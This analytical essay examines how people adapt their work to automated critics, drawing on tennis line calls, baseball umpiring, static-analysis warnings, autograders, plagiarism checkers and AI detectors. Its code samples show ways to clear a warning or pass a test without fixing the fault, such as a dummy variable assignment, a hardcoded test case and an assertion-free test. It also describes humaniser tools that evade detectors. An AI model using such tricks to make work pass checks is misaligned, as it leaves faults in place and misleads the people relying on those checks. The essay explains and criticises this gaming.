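Promising a final human decision reduced the effect without removing it. When participants learned that an AI would assess them first and a human would make the final choice, their median rank sum was 19, compared with 18 for an AI alone and 20 for a human alone. A company that puts an AI critic before its human reviewers may therefore still get work partly tailored to the critic.

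These participants changed how they described themselves, but nobody tested whether they could do analytical work. In exploratory results, people expecting an AI to judge them also described themselves as less creative and as putting in less effort, but these self-ratings don't show how much effort they actually put in. The one field trial, with 278 freelancers applying for an event-planning job, found a similar shift towards analytical self-descriptions (4.41 against 4.02), though the hiring platform did not allow proper random assignment.

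### Line calls under Hawk-Eye

Tennis officials know exactly what the machine judging them will measure, which is whether the ball landed in or out. Since 2006 many professional tournaments have used Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 mm according to its maker. Officials make their calls without seeing its reading. If a player challenges a call, the reading appears on a stadium screen and replaces the official's call if the two differ. Players have two or three challenges per set and lose one only if it fails.

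Hawk-Eye was recording balls at some tennis tournaments before players could challenge calls. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) uses these recordings to count officials' mistakes with and without the prospect of review. The recordings do not include the calls, so the researchers inferred them from challenge records and from how each point continued, and checked their method against video. The data cover 698 men's singles matches from 2005 to 2008, including 109 played without review.

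Once their calls were subject to review, officials called more of the closest balls in. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, less than a third of a tennis ball's width, the share wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls up to 20 mm inside the line, the share wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points, though that drop alone could be chance (p = 0.26). But wrong "out" calls fell by 7.7 points for balls 20 to 40 mm inside, and the contrast between the two sides of the line is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.03).

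The likely reason is that the two kinds of reversal have different consequences. If an official lets play continue after a ball that was out, a successful challenge usually settles who won the point. If an official calls a good ball out, play stops, and a review can't resume the rally. The chair umpire then has to decide whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and award the point or order a replay, which the players can dispute. An official who is unsure can avoid that dispute by calling the ball in.

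Officials shifted towards calling close balls "in", even though challenges corrected 34% of mistaken "in" calls within 100 mm of the line and only 22% of mistaken "out" calls. Officials who only wanted to be overturned less often might have shifted towards "out" instead. The shift makes more sense if they cared about how unpleasant a reversal would be. Their behaviour during matches is consistent with this. After a reversal, they became less likely to repeat the same kind of mistake on later close calls, and they adjusted more after a mistaken "out" call than after a mistaken "in" call.

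The evidence is weaker because nobody chose at random which tournaments would adopt review. Nearly all the matches without it came earlier, and the two sets of tournaments differ in other ways. When the researchers compared only tournaments observed both with and without review, the contrast between the two sides of the line shrank from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.15). A leading official from the period told them that training, assessment and instructions to line judges had not changed substantially. Even if review caused the shift, any kind of review might have had the same effect, since these courts had nothing comparable before Hawk-Eye.

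Officials showed no sign of relaxing and becoming less accurate overall once a machine could correct them. Within 100 mm of the line, their mistake rate was 1.1 points lower under review, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For serves within 20 mm of the line, though, the mistake rate rose by 7.3 points. Serves are much faster than other shots, so extra attention has less room to help. On other shots within 100 mm, the mistake rate fell by 2.3 points, which may mean that officials took more care where it could help.

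Whether this response made review more or less valuable depends on which kind of mistake is worse. The table compares the mistakes that remained after challenges with those that would have remained if officials had kept calling balls as they did before.

| Mistakes per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" |
|---|---|---|
| Made by officials without review | 5.61 | 8.28 |
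| Left after challenges, if officials had not changed | 3.71 | 6.49 |
| Made by officials under review | 6.19 | 6.27 |
| Left after challenges, as officials really behaved | 4.10 | 4.92 |

The officials' response left 0.39 more mistaken "in" calls and 1.57 fewer mistaken "out" calls. If the two do equal harm and correcting them has no drawbacks, review is worth about 32% more than forecast from the officials' old habits. If a mistaken "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call, review is worth less than forecast.

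A buyer who ignores how officials respond to review could make the wrong decision. Suppose Hawk-Eye costs $50,000 for a week on one court with 625 close calls, and each uncorrected mistake costs the organisers $4,000 for a wrong "in" call or $400 for a wrong "out" call. If the buyer assumes that officials won't change how they make calls, the expected savings are about $51,800, so the system seems to pay for itself. Based on the calls officials actually made under review, it saves about $46,000, which is less than it costs. These sums use raw error rates and invented losses, but buyers of any critic could make the same mistake if they test it only on work done before it was introduced.

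### Baseball umpires and the automated strike zone

Major League Baseball introduced a similar arrangement, the Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) challenge system, in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball otherwise. The batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately challenge the call, and camera tracking decides it. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. Blum (2026), in *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, reports that 54% of challenged calls in the first season were wrong by the system's measure, and that catchers' challenges succeeded far more often than batters'.

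Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed 4.1 million calls from 2015 to August 2026, using a model that separates two ways in which umpires can change. For a pitch that crosses the plate *d* inches inside one edge of the zone, the chance that the umpire calls a strike is

$$P(\text{strike}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d+\alpha)/\sigma}}$$

where α is the distance by which the umpire's own boundary lies outside a fixed reference edge, and σ measures how blurred that boundary is. Umpires who see or concentrate better have a smaller σ and can make fewer mistakes of both kinds. Umpires who merely become more reluctant to call strikes have a smaller α. They wrongly call fewer strikes on pitches outside the zone, but they tend to miss more real strikes.

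In 2026 α fell well below its trend over the previous eleven seasons, while σ stayed close to its trend. The errors changed accordingly. Umpires called strikes on 25% of four-seam fastballs just outside the zone, down from an average of 42% in earlier seasons. They wrongly called balls on 15% of those just inside it, the same share as before. For changeups, which are slower, the share of pitches just inside the zone wrongly called balls rose from 13% to 18%.

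The challenge system may not have caused this. It was introduced for all umpires at once, along with a new official definition of the strike zone. Lee and colleagues adjusted their estimates of α for the new definition, but they warn that the data cannot fully separate its effect from that of review. They also used the 2026 zone to count errors in every season, so some of the earlier "mistakes" may have been correct calls under the rules of the time.

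Changes within a single game are more informative, because the definition of the zone stays the same throughout. After a challenge showed that an umpire had called too tight a zone, the umpire's boundary moved outward for the rest of that game, compared with games in which the challenged call stood. The movement was concentrated on the edge where the mistake had occurred. Umpires seemed to move inward after the opposite correction, but that result could be chance. Neither adjustment was detectable by the start of the umpire's next game, so the corrections do not seem to have produced a lasting improvement in judgement. *Avoiding Being Caught* (Michopoulos, Newberry and colleagues, 2026), which Almog and colleagues cite in the tennis study, provides further evidence that umpires can shift their threshold during a game when the pressure from challenges is greater on one side than on the other.

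Some of the changes in 2026 look like improvements. In earlier seasons, umpires had tended to give batters with many All-Star selections a smaller strike zone, which makes batting easier, and this favouritism decreased. If the prospect of a challenge caused the decrease, then shaping their calls to pass the critic made umpires better at their job.

The tracking is precise, but it corrects only the calls players dispute, and they challenged about 5% of the calls they could have. When an umpire's error was between one and three inches, the batting side challenged 19% to 30% of the time and the fielding side 31% to 65%. Players cannot see the exact path of the ball, and if a challenge fails, they lose one they may need later. The system therefore catches a much smaller share of errors than it would if the cameras were used to call every pitch.

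### Aiming at the critic, reduced effort, or neither

The self-presentation studies are the strongest evidence that people change their behaviour to suit the critic, because the researchers controlled the assessor and, in two of the studies, what people believed about it. The tennis results probably show the same behaviour in real work, with officials trying to avoid the most awkward kind of reversal. The overall change in baseball is weaker evidence because of the new strike zone, although the adjustments within games support the same conclusion.

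Only the caption experiment offers much evidence of reduced effort, and its results are mixed. ChatGPT's lower grades and the extra pasting fit that explanation, but captions also got longer, and people who typed their own spent as much time as before. The pasting is also ambiguous, because workers might have used ChatGPT to save effort, to produce prose that ChatGPT would rate highly, or because they thought a machine was less likely than a person to disapprove.

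Some findings show neither behaviour. Tennis officials did not become less accurate overall when a machine could correct them, and the imprecision in baseball umpires' judgement followed its earlier trend. The students' higher raw grades for captions written for ChatGPT were mostly due to length and pasted text.

None of these studies tests the multitask model's central prediction, that authors will neglect defects the critic cannot detect. ChatGPT and the students graded captions by the same three criteria, and the tracking systems in tennis and baseball measure exactly what the official has to judge. Testing the prediction requires a critic that covers only part of the task and a separate measure of how well people do the rest.

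## Programmers and static analysis

Static analysis comes closer to testing that prediction. Analysers detect only some kinds of fault, and software projects keep records of the bugs that people find later. Researchers can also see how programmers removed each warning, including through changes that left the program's behaviour the same.

### From pattern to warning

A static analyser first converts a program's text into a tree that shows which expressions belong to each statement and which statements belong to each function. Simple checks search this tree for suspicious patterns, such as a variable that receives a value and never appears again. More elaborate checks follow values from one function into another. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes how the company's analyser, Infer, found a place in the encryption library OpenSSL where the program might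 try to use an empty value. Infer's account of how this could happen had 61 steps.

A warning means that some code matches a pattern, and the match may or may not be a fault. In this invented example, Pylint, a popular analyser for Python, would warn that the function never uses `discount`:

```python
def invoice_total(price, quantity, discount):
    return price * quantity
```

If customers are supposed to get the discount, the warning has exposed a real fault, and the programmer can fix it:

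```python
def invoice_total(price, quantity, discount):
    return price * quantity - discount
```

The programmer could instead rewrite the code so that the pattern no longer matches. The extra line below mentions `discount` without doing anything useful with it, so the warning disappears and customers still pay too much:

```python
def invoice_total(price, quantity, discount):
    _ = discount
    return price * quantity
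```

A suppression has the same effect, but openly. It is a comment that tells Pylint not to report this warning here:

```python
def invoice_total(price, quantity, discount):  # pylint: disable=unused-argument
    return price * quantity
```

Or the programmer can change the project's settings, so that Pylint stops reporting unused arguments anywhere:

```ini
[MESSAGES CONTROL]
disable=unused-argument
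```

Only the first of these edits helps a customer who is owed a discount. But suppose the company's software passes the same three values to every pricing function, and this one is for gift cards, which the company never discounts. Then the original code was right and the "fix" would introduce a fault. Suppressing the warning is the best choice in that case, because it also lets the next programmer see that somebody considered the question. Nobody can tell which of these happened just from the fact that the warning is gone.

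Even a sincere fix can remove the warning and still be wrong. Pylint's warning would also disappear if the programmer wrote `price * quantity * discount`, but three items at $20 with $5 off would then cost $300 instead of $55.

Some rewrites are harder to judge. Pylint warns about functions with too many return statements, which can be a sign of tangled logic. *Which Alert Removals are Beneficial?* (Amit, 2026) points out that a programmer can remove the warning by storing the result in a variable and returning it once at the end. The function then has as many branches as before.

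### When programmers act on warnings

In 2006 Google began running FindBugs, an analyser for Java, over its whole codebase every night and listing the results on a dashboard. Few engineers looked at it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports that in 2009 hundreds of engineers took part in a week devoted to the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 warnings, filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640. Many warnings were correct but concerned faults too minor to be worth fixing.

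At first, Facebook's Infer team ran its analyser each night on the company's Android code and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to resolve them. Almost none of the developers acted on them. The team then made Infer comment on each code change during review, and the fix rate rose above 70%.

| How programmers received the warnings | Share fixed |
|---|---|
| Google, a week devoted to a list of warnings | 16% of those reviewed |
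| Facebook, issues assigned from a nightly list | Close to 0% |
| Facebook, comments during code review | Over 70% |

Facebook's developers gave two reasons for the difference. To deal with an issue from the nightly list, they had to drop their current work and recall other code, and the issue was often unrelated to anything they were working on. A comment during review arrived while they were already thinking about the code it concerned.

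Timing probably mattered a great deal, since the analyser and its rate of false alarms were the same in both cases. But some of the improvement at Facebook may have come from more useful warnings. During review, Infer normally reported only problems that the new change introduced, while the nightly list covered the whole codebase, including older code whose worst faults had often already been exposed by tests and users. Google's surveys fit this explanation, as engineers considered 74% of the issues that appeared while they were building a program to be real problems, but only 21% of those in code they had already submitted.

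A 70% fix rate is good evidence that programmers respond to an analyser, but weaker evidence of how much the software improves. Distefano and colleagues count a report made during review as acted on if the developer edits the change so that the report goes away, so both `- discount` and `_ = discount` would qualify.

Google's later system, Tricorder, also comments during code review. Sadowski and colleagues give no overall fix rate for it, but they report that reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, while reviewers and authors together clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day. Reviewers usually withhold approval until the author has dealt with every comment, so an advisory warning can become a requirement once a human reviewer has decided that it deserves attention.

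The Tricorder team disables any analyser that gets more than 10% "Not useful" clicks, until its developers improve it. The team doesn't assume that an unpopular warning is incorrect. About once a week, someone complained that a check on text formatting was wrong, and every time the check was right. The complaints stopped when the team reworded the message to explain the rule. A programmer who ignores a correct warning may have misunderstood it.

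Google is stricter about checks that stop a program from building. These must concern correctness, never stop the build for correct code and be easy to fix, if possible automatically. For warnings during review, programmers apply about 3,000 automated fixes a day. In the ten-hour example, repairs like these would take almost no time away from the unchecked defects, and a programmer who can fix a fault with one click has little reason to disguise it. Google's rules therefore avoid much of the conflict in the multitask model, but they also mean that the build checks leave out faults that are hard to detect or repair.

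### What suppressions hide

*An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted 7,357 suppressions in 46 popular Python projects that use Pylint, about 1.1 per 1,000 lines of code. Fourteen projects had none, and one had 3,200. More than a third of the suppressions concerned conventions such as naming, and only 0.5% concerned security. Programmers mostly added suppressions when they added new code, to keep new warnings from appearing.

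In ten of these projects, the researchers tested whether each suppression still had an effect. Of 1,873 suppressions, 952 (50.8%) affected no warning. Some programmers had fixed the code and forgotten to delete the comment. Another 99 suppressions used a warning name that Pylint's developers had since changed. So a raw count of suppressions exaggerates how much programmers are hiding.

An old suppression can also hide new warnings. Hu and colleagues followed 1,537 suppressions through later edits and found 59 that came to cover more warnings than before, at least 184 in total. One comment near the top of a test file originally hid three warnings and later hid 56 more, all about a different part of the program. In 36 of the 59 cases, one programmer added the suppression and another made the edit that brought the new warnings. The later programmer sees a clean report and may conclude that the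 new code is fine, although the analyser did detect something. That would be over-reliance, which can happen without anyone trying to satisfy the analyser. The researchers call these cases only potentially unintended, because some programmers may have wanted the suppression to cover the new code too.

Two studies appear to disagree about how often a suppression hides a fault that somebody ought to repair. Hu and colleagues collected reasons for 459 suppressed warnings and found that false positives, where the analyser was wrong, were the most common, at 34.4%. In *Quieting the Static*, a 2023 study of Java projects that use FindBugs or its successor SpotBugs, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis found that false positives explained only 5% of the sampled suppressions in settings files and 4% of those in the code itself.

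Most of the gap comes from how the studies define a false positive. Liargkovas and colleagues use the term only when the analyser misidentifies the code. They call it a wrong tool assumption when the analyser finds the right pattern but the pattern is harmless in that program or the suggested repair would be excessive. Wrong tool assumptions make up 40% of the suppressions in settings files and 34% of those in code. Hu and colleagues count some similar cases as false positives, for example when an analyser applied one testing framework's rules to tests written for another. In the Java study, false positives and wrong tool assumptions together make up 45% of suppressions in settings files and 38% of those in code, both higher than Hu and colleagues' figure.

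The samples differ as well. More than half of the warnings that Hu and colleagues classified came from student projects, and 51 of the 158 false positives occurred because one component could not read a newer JavaScript feature. In the professional Python projects alone, 31% of the warnings were false positives.

Studies still disagree about how often programmers suppress correct warnings instead of fixing the code. Liargkovas and colleagues attributed 27% of the suppressions in settings files and 34% of those in code to technical debt, meaning work that a team postpones and that may cause problems later. Most of the cases in code looked easy to fix. Hu and colleagues found that programmers had judged the repair too much work for too little benefit in only 7.4% of cases, and that another 3.3% involved unfinished code.

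The results may differ partly because of who judged the suppressions. Hu and colleagues relied partly on explanations from the programmers, and on students who had to justify each remaining warning in a graded assignment. People defending their own suppressions have a motive to call the warning wrong or unimportant. Liargkovas and colleagues judged the code themselves, and outsiders can overlook a good reason that the programmer never wrote down. Together, the studies suggest that at most about a third of suppressions hide something worth fixing. Even those may not be attempts to game the analyser, because programmers sometimes suppress a warning and fix the fault later.

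Suppressing too few warnings is also risky. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports on a filtered collection of warnings from an analyser at the Chinese technology company Tencent, of which 328 were false alarms and 105 were real bugs. Because the collection was filtered, these figures don't give the analyser's overall error rate, but a team required to change the code for every warning in it would have spent most of its effort on code that already worked.

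Following the analyser's advice might also have broken some of the code. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes a Java program in which the analyser SonarQube reported a field as unused and recommended deleting it. An add-on library used the field to generate other code, so deleting it would have stopped the program from working. SonarQube's developers later corrected the rule.

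### What the analysers miss

For years, general-purpose analysers caught very few of the bugs in real Java programs. *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (Habib and Pradel, 2018) tested three of them on 594 known bugs from 15 projects, and together they caught 4.5%, or about 27. *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (Karampatsis and Sutton, 2020) looked only at simple bugs that programmers had fixed by changing one statement, and SpotBugs flagged about 12% of them. Even that figure was generous, because any warning on the right line counted as a success. With all its warnings switched on, SpotBugs also reported more than 200 million other possible bugs.

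More recent tests show higher catch rates for narrower classes of fault. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (Hassler, Görz and Lipp, 2025) used 112 known security vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. The analyser CodeQL flagged 31 of them (28%), a count taken before the researchers checked the matches by hand. They counted a match when a tool reported a similar enough type of fault in the right function, so some of these matches may have been lucky.

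They also tested 13 fuzzers, which feed huge numbers of generated inputs to the software and watch for crashes. The fuzzers and the analysers found almost entirely different vulnerabilities, so running both kinds of tool catches considerably more than running either alone. After the manual check, most of the vulnerabilities had still not been found by any tool.

A company can do better by building an analyser to find the faults it cares about most. Facebook's analyser Zoncolan, which follows data through the company's server code, found 43.3% of the company's known severe security bugs. As with AI reviewers, all these percentages depend on the choice of bugs and, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) note, on the method of testing.

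The lowest figures probably understate what analysers contribute, because collections of known bugs contain only mistakes that got into a project's shared code. If the programmers had already been using an analyser, they would have fixed many of the mistakes it could detect before sharing the code. But the remaining bugs are the ones that matter to a human reviewer, and the older studies suggest that a clean report from a general-purpose analyser is weak evidence that the code is free of them.

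Those bugs can also be the more harmful ones. *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests* (Wagner, Jürjens and colleagues, 2005) compared three early Java analysers with a review of one small program by three developers. The review found every type of defect that the tools found, as well as wrong results and a case that the program's logic had ignored. Across all the programs studied, most of the tools' correct warnings concerned matters such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain. The tools were more thorough at finding these, catching seven unused variables in the reviewed program while the developers noticed one. A single review of a small program is thin evidence, but *An Empirical Study on Bug Severity Estimation Using Source Code Metrics* (Mashhadi, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2022) suggests why the pattern might be common. It found that a bug's severity depends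 mostly on what the software is supposed to do, which is information an analyser usually doesn't have.

People can extend what an analyser covers by adding rules. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (2023), a summary of research by Sahar Mehrpour and Thomas LaToza, reports that analysers might detect as many as three quarters of all bugs if developers turned the problems they find in code review into rules. But somebody has to recognise a kind of fault before writing a rule for it. Language-model reviewers can sometimes find faults without such a rule.

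### Whether clearing warnings prevents faults

Amit used Pylint warnings in open-source Python projects to investigate, in two ways, whether software has fewer bugs after programmers clear an analyser's warnings.

In the first, a randomised trial, a program chose at random which files to edit and which to leave alone. Amit made 521 small edits, each to clear a single type of warning, and offered them to the projects' owners. The trial deliberately included some trivial warnings, such as unnecessary brackets. If clearing those seemed to help as much as simplifying a long function, the benefit would probably have come from somebody paying attention to the file.

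Edits that cleared warnings about overly complicated functions made those functions simpler. Amit measured this by counting branches, the points where a program chooses between paths. In functions flagged for too many statements, the count fell by 13.6 on average. The total for the whole file didn't necessarily fall, because the usual fix moves part of a long function into a new one. Among edits to functions flagged for too many branches, the file's total fell in 32% of cases, where the program could reuse the new function. It rose by at least five in 10% of cases.

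The owners accepted 271 of the edits, too few to say much about later bugs, so Amit also looked for cases where programmers had removed the same kinds of warning during their ordinary work. He found 8,245. Of these, 3,409 had enough edits before and after the change to compare the share that were bug fixes, which Amit identified from the programmers' own descriptions. Some ways of reducing complexity appeared to lower that share by 5.5 percentage points, for example from 25% to 19.5% of the edits to a file. Amit estimates that a third of Python files could benefit.

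This is encouraging, but the estimate has several weaknesses. Programmers may simplify a file just after a run of bugs, when bugs would probably have become less frequent anyway. The share of bug fixes also falls if people add more features. Amit reports the types of edit that looked most beneficial, so some of the apparent benefit may be luck.

The main doubt is whether the benefit would remain if programmers were trying to clear the warnings. Amit ran Pylint on the projects' histories, whether or not their developers had used it. Only 32% of the edits that removed a warning were described as reorganising the code, and 6% just deleted code. Many warnings disappeared as a by-product of other work. Someone who needs a clean report quickly may choose an easier edit, such as replacing seven return statements with one and leaving every branch in place. That would remove the warning without the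 simplification that seems to prevent bugs.

AI agents can now do much of the work of clearing warnings. The agent built by Joos and colleagues decides whether a warning is justified, then repairs the code or suppresses the warning. It accepts its own edit only if the program still builds, the warning disappears without causing new ones, and the existing tests pass. The researchers inspected its work on 291 warnings, each from a different rule. They found that 89.0% of the edits passed all the automatic checks and 86.3% were also correct, so only about three in every hundred edits that passed were wrong.

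The agent also removes most of the expense and effort of clearing warnings, at about three cents and four minutes each. None of these studies measured whether programmers spend the time saved on defects the tools don't check for, or whether pressure to clear warnings makes them neglect other faults, so the multitask model's prediction is untested here too.

### Coverage, accessibility scores and autograders

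Test coverage is the share of a program's code that runs during its tests. Code that never runs in a test could contain any fault at all, so low coverage is a useful warning. High coverage is less informative, because a test can run code without checking the result:

```python
def test_invoice_total():
    invoice_total(20, 3, 5)
```

This test runs every line of the faulty invoice function, giving it 100% coverage, and passes even though the customer gets no discount. Adding `assert` before the call and `== 55` after it would expose the fault but wouldn't raise coverage, so a programmer who aims only at the percentage has no reason to do it.

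Karampatsis and Sutton cite research in which code with unit tests did not seem to fail less often, and higher coverage was correlated with more failures. Bad tests could explain this, but teams may also write more tests for code that is complicated or has failed before. Coverage would then be correlated with failures even if every test were useful.

In *Building the most inaccessible site possible with a perfect Lighthouse score* (2019), the web developer Manuel Matuzovic deliberately made a page that people could not use with a keyboard, a mouse or a screen reader, which is software that reads pages aloud to blind people. Lighthouse, Google's automated tool for auditing web pages, still gave it full marks for accessibility. An automated check can confirm that a picture has a text description, for example, but it would also pass a description that reads "picture". Matuzovic set out to defeat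 the tool, so the page doesn't show how ordinary developers behave. Most of the changes such tools recommend do help disabled people, and a developer who adds an accurate description to every picture has improved the site even if the score was the only motive.

Students have a stronger reason to care about the score, because it can be their grade. An autograder runs a set of tests on a student's program and returns a mark, often within minutes and as many times as the student likes. Suppose an assignment asks for a function that recognises leap years, and the autograder reports a wrong answer for 1900. A student could respond like this:

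```python
def is_leap(year):
    if year == 1900:
        return False
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The failing test now passes, but the function is still wrong about 1800 and 2100 because the student has not learned the rule for century years. In *Stop the (Autograder) Insanity*, Elisa Baniassad and colleagues (2021) reported that students tuned their code to an autograder, and tried penalties to discourage it. Such behaviour can be hard to classify, because a student who resubmits after every small edit may be aiming at the tests or may be using the autograder to avoid testing the program themselves. Extra hidden tests would show whether the program works, but a failure could have either cause.

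Hu and colleagues studied a course in which groups of four students built mobile apps and ran static analysers on them. The course rewarded groups for fixing every warning except those they could show to be unhelpful. Sixteen of the 46 groups left no warnings. The other 30 left 274, and the researchers found solid reasons for leaving all but 34. These students could keep code they believed was right and explain why, while a student who disagrees with an autograder's test usually has to change the program to get the mark.

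## Writers, plagiarism checkers and AI detectors

Unlike autograders, which at least run the student's program, the plagiarism checkers and AI detectors that universities use on essays don't measure an essay's quality. Writers can change either tool's result without improving the essay, and honest writers sometimes have as much reason to try as dishonest ones.

### What a similarity score measures

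Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, uses a simple form of text matching to measure how much of an essay came from a chatbot:

$$t(S,A) = \frac{|T_3(S) \cap T_3(A)|}{|T_3(S)|}$$

where *T*<sub>3</sub>(*S*) is the set of three-word runs in the submitted text and *T*<sub>3</sub>(*A*) is the set in a possible source. The result is the share of the essay's runs that also occur in the source. Commercial checkers such as Turnitin are more elaborate, but they too report a share of matching text.

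Suppose a history book contains the sentence "The treaty ended the war but left the border unsettled", which has eight three-word runs. A student could use it in several ways:

| What the student writes | Matching runs | Plagiarism? |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence in quotation marks, with a citation | 100% | No |
| The sentence with no quotation marks or citation | 100% | Yes |
| "The agreement ended the war but left the frontier unsettled", with no citation | 50% | Yes |
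| "Peace came, although nobody had settled where one country stopped", with no citation | 0% | Yes, if the point is the book's own |
| The same rewording, with a citation | 0% | No |

The score measures overlap, so somebody has to read the matches to decide whether any are plagiarism. Instructors can usually tell the checker to ignore quotations, which deals with the first row. A student who has copied the sentence can then lower the score by quoting it properly or by swapping a few words, but only quoting it makes the essay more honest. If the checker counts quotations, quoting the sentence properly doesn't lower the score, and a student who has cited everything can lower it only by quoting less.

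Many universities let students see the plagiarism checker's report before they submit. Davis and Carroll (2009), in *Formative feedback within plagiarism education*, studied international students who went through the report on a draft with their tutors. The final versions had less plagiarism, fewer citation errors and better paraphrasing, so the feedback seems to have improved more than the wording. But essays usually improve between drafts anyway, and students learn things from a tutor's explanation of each match that they can't learn from the score alone. A stronger test would be whether the same students cite better in a later essay written without a report.

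Warning students that software will check their work also seems to reduce copying. Tabach summarises two studies of this. In a 2008 study, plagiarism among medical students fell from 21% to 2% after their school introduced checking software together with penalties. In a 2010 study at the University of Botswana, it fell from 20.5% to 16.2% when students were warned about Turnitin. Both studies measured plagiarism with matching software, so the rates would also have fallen if students had learned to disguise copied passages.

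### Disguised, translated and commissioned text

Some published scientists, or the people who wrote papers for them, went much further in disguising text. In *Tortured phrases* (2021), Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov collected strange substitutes for standard technical terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence", "colossal information" for "big data", and "profound neural organization" for "deep neural network". Cabanac and his colleagues suspected that authors had run existing text through software that replaces words with synonyms or translates a passage into another language and back. Such software treats a fixed term as a string of ordinary words, so the changes that keep a plagiarism checker from matching the text to its source also garble the term.

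The phrases turned up in hundreds of papers. The new wording helped with matching checkers because it no longer resembled the source, but it made the papers worse for readers and, in places, meaningless. Editors and peer reviewers also let these papers through, although they could have noticed without software that "counterfeit consciousness" is not a field of research. The published text does not show whether the reviewers trusted a low similarity score or barely read the papers.

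Cabanac later built a screening tool that searches for known tortured phrases. It can't find phrases that nobody has listed, and a modern language model can reword a passage without mangling its technical terms.

Translation also defeats matching, because a passage translated from Czech into English has no phrases in common with the original. Foltýnek, Dlabolová and colleagues (2020) tested 15 checkers in *Testing of support tools for plagiarism detection*, and the tools were much better at finding copied passages than paraphrased or translated ones.

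An essay that a student buys from a professional writer may contain no copied text. Turnitin cannot detect such work, according to Capilano University's *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026). Human markers can detect some of it. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith (2018), in *Can markers detect contract cheating?*, gave seven experienced markers 20 psychology assignments, six of them bought. The markers identified 62% of the bought essays and correctly accepted 96% of the genuine ones. The 62% is the kind of conditional catch rate that matters most here, because it measures how often markers catch work that the checker misses. It probably overstates what markers would catch in ordinary marking, since these markers knew they were looking for bought essays.

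### What AI detectors measure

Text from a language model gives a matching checker nothing to find either, which is why universities turned to AI detectors. Many early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model can predict a text. If the model gives the *i*th word of an *N*-word text a probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{p_i}\right)^{1/N}$$

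If the model gave every word a one-in-twenty chance, the perplexity would be 20. Language models tend to produce likely words, so their prose usually has low perplexity, as does the prose of people who use a small vocabulary or follow a conventional pattern closely. Newer commercial detectors, such as GPTZero and Pangram, learn stylistic differences from large numbers of human and AI texts.

The best AI detectors now raise very few false alarms on text that people wrote without AI. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas found that only Pangram, among the tools they tested, could keep false alarms at or below 0.5% without becoming less accurate. An open-source alternative misclassified up to 78% of human text, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's 2025 brief on the study. The study's test passages came from blogs, news articles, novels, résumés and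 two kinds of review, according to Chicago Booth, the researchers' business school, so the results may not carry over to student essays. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI-generated ones.

Detectors do much worse when a person and a language model have both worked on the text. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, took 306 abstracts that scientists and scholars had published between 2013 and 2015, before ChatGPT existed. They had a language model polish each abstract and, separately, write a new one from the full article. Then they ran the AI versions through a "humaniser", a program that rewrites AI text to evade detectors.

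| Version of the abstract | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Original polished by AI | 64% | 38% |
| New abstract written by AI | 97% | 84% |
| All AI versions after the humaniser | 1.5% | 4% |

A scholar who wrote every idea and then asked for help with the English was therefore far more likely to be flagged than one who had the whole abstract generated and then disguised. The instructions asked the model to improve the prose and change at least something, which goes beyond correcting grammar and which some universities would forbid. But a teacher can't tell from a detector's score whether the writer broke a rule, or which one. Du and Koga (2025) discuss a similar result for letters to medical journals in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*. Detectors classified 97% to 100% of the original letters as human but flagged 75%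 to 85% after ChatGPT had polished them.

Karr and colleagues also tried GPT-5 Nano, a small general-purpose language model, as a detector. It flagged 47% of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015 as AI-written. Teachers who ask a chatbot whether AI wrote an essay may be getting similarly unreliable answers.

Even a very low rate of false alarms adds up. Finding none among 306 abstracts is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%. Washington State University ran 148,547 pieces of student work through Turnitin's detector in one term, and Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, calculates that a 1% rate would mean almost 1,485 false flags. (The sum assumes that students wrote all of the work themselves, so the real number at that rate would be somewhat lower.)

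The chance that a flagged student is innocent depends on how many students are using AI, which a teacher usually doesn't know. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If AI wrote 50 of 1,000 essays, the detector would flag 40 of those and nine or ten written by students, so about one accusation in five would be false. If AI wrote 500, the detector would flag 400 of those and five written by students, so about one accusation in eighty would be false.

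### The 61% false-alarm rate

Critics of detectors often quote a 61% false-alarm rate on essays by non-native English speakers. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) and *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, an August 2026 blog post by Do, both give the figure without a date. It comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, who tested seven detectors within months of ChatGPT's release.

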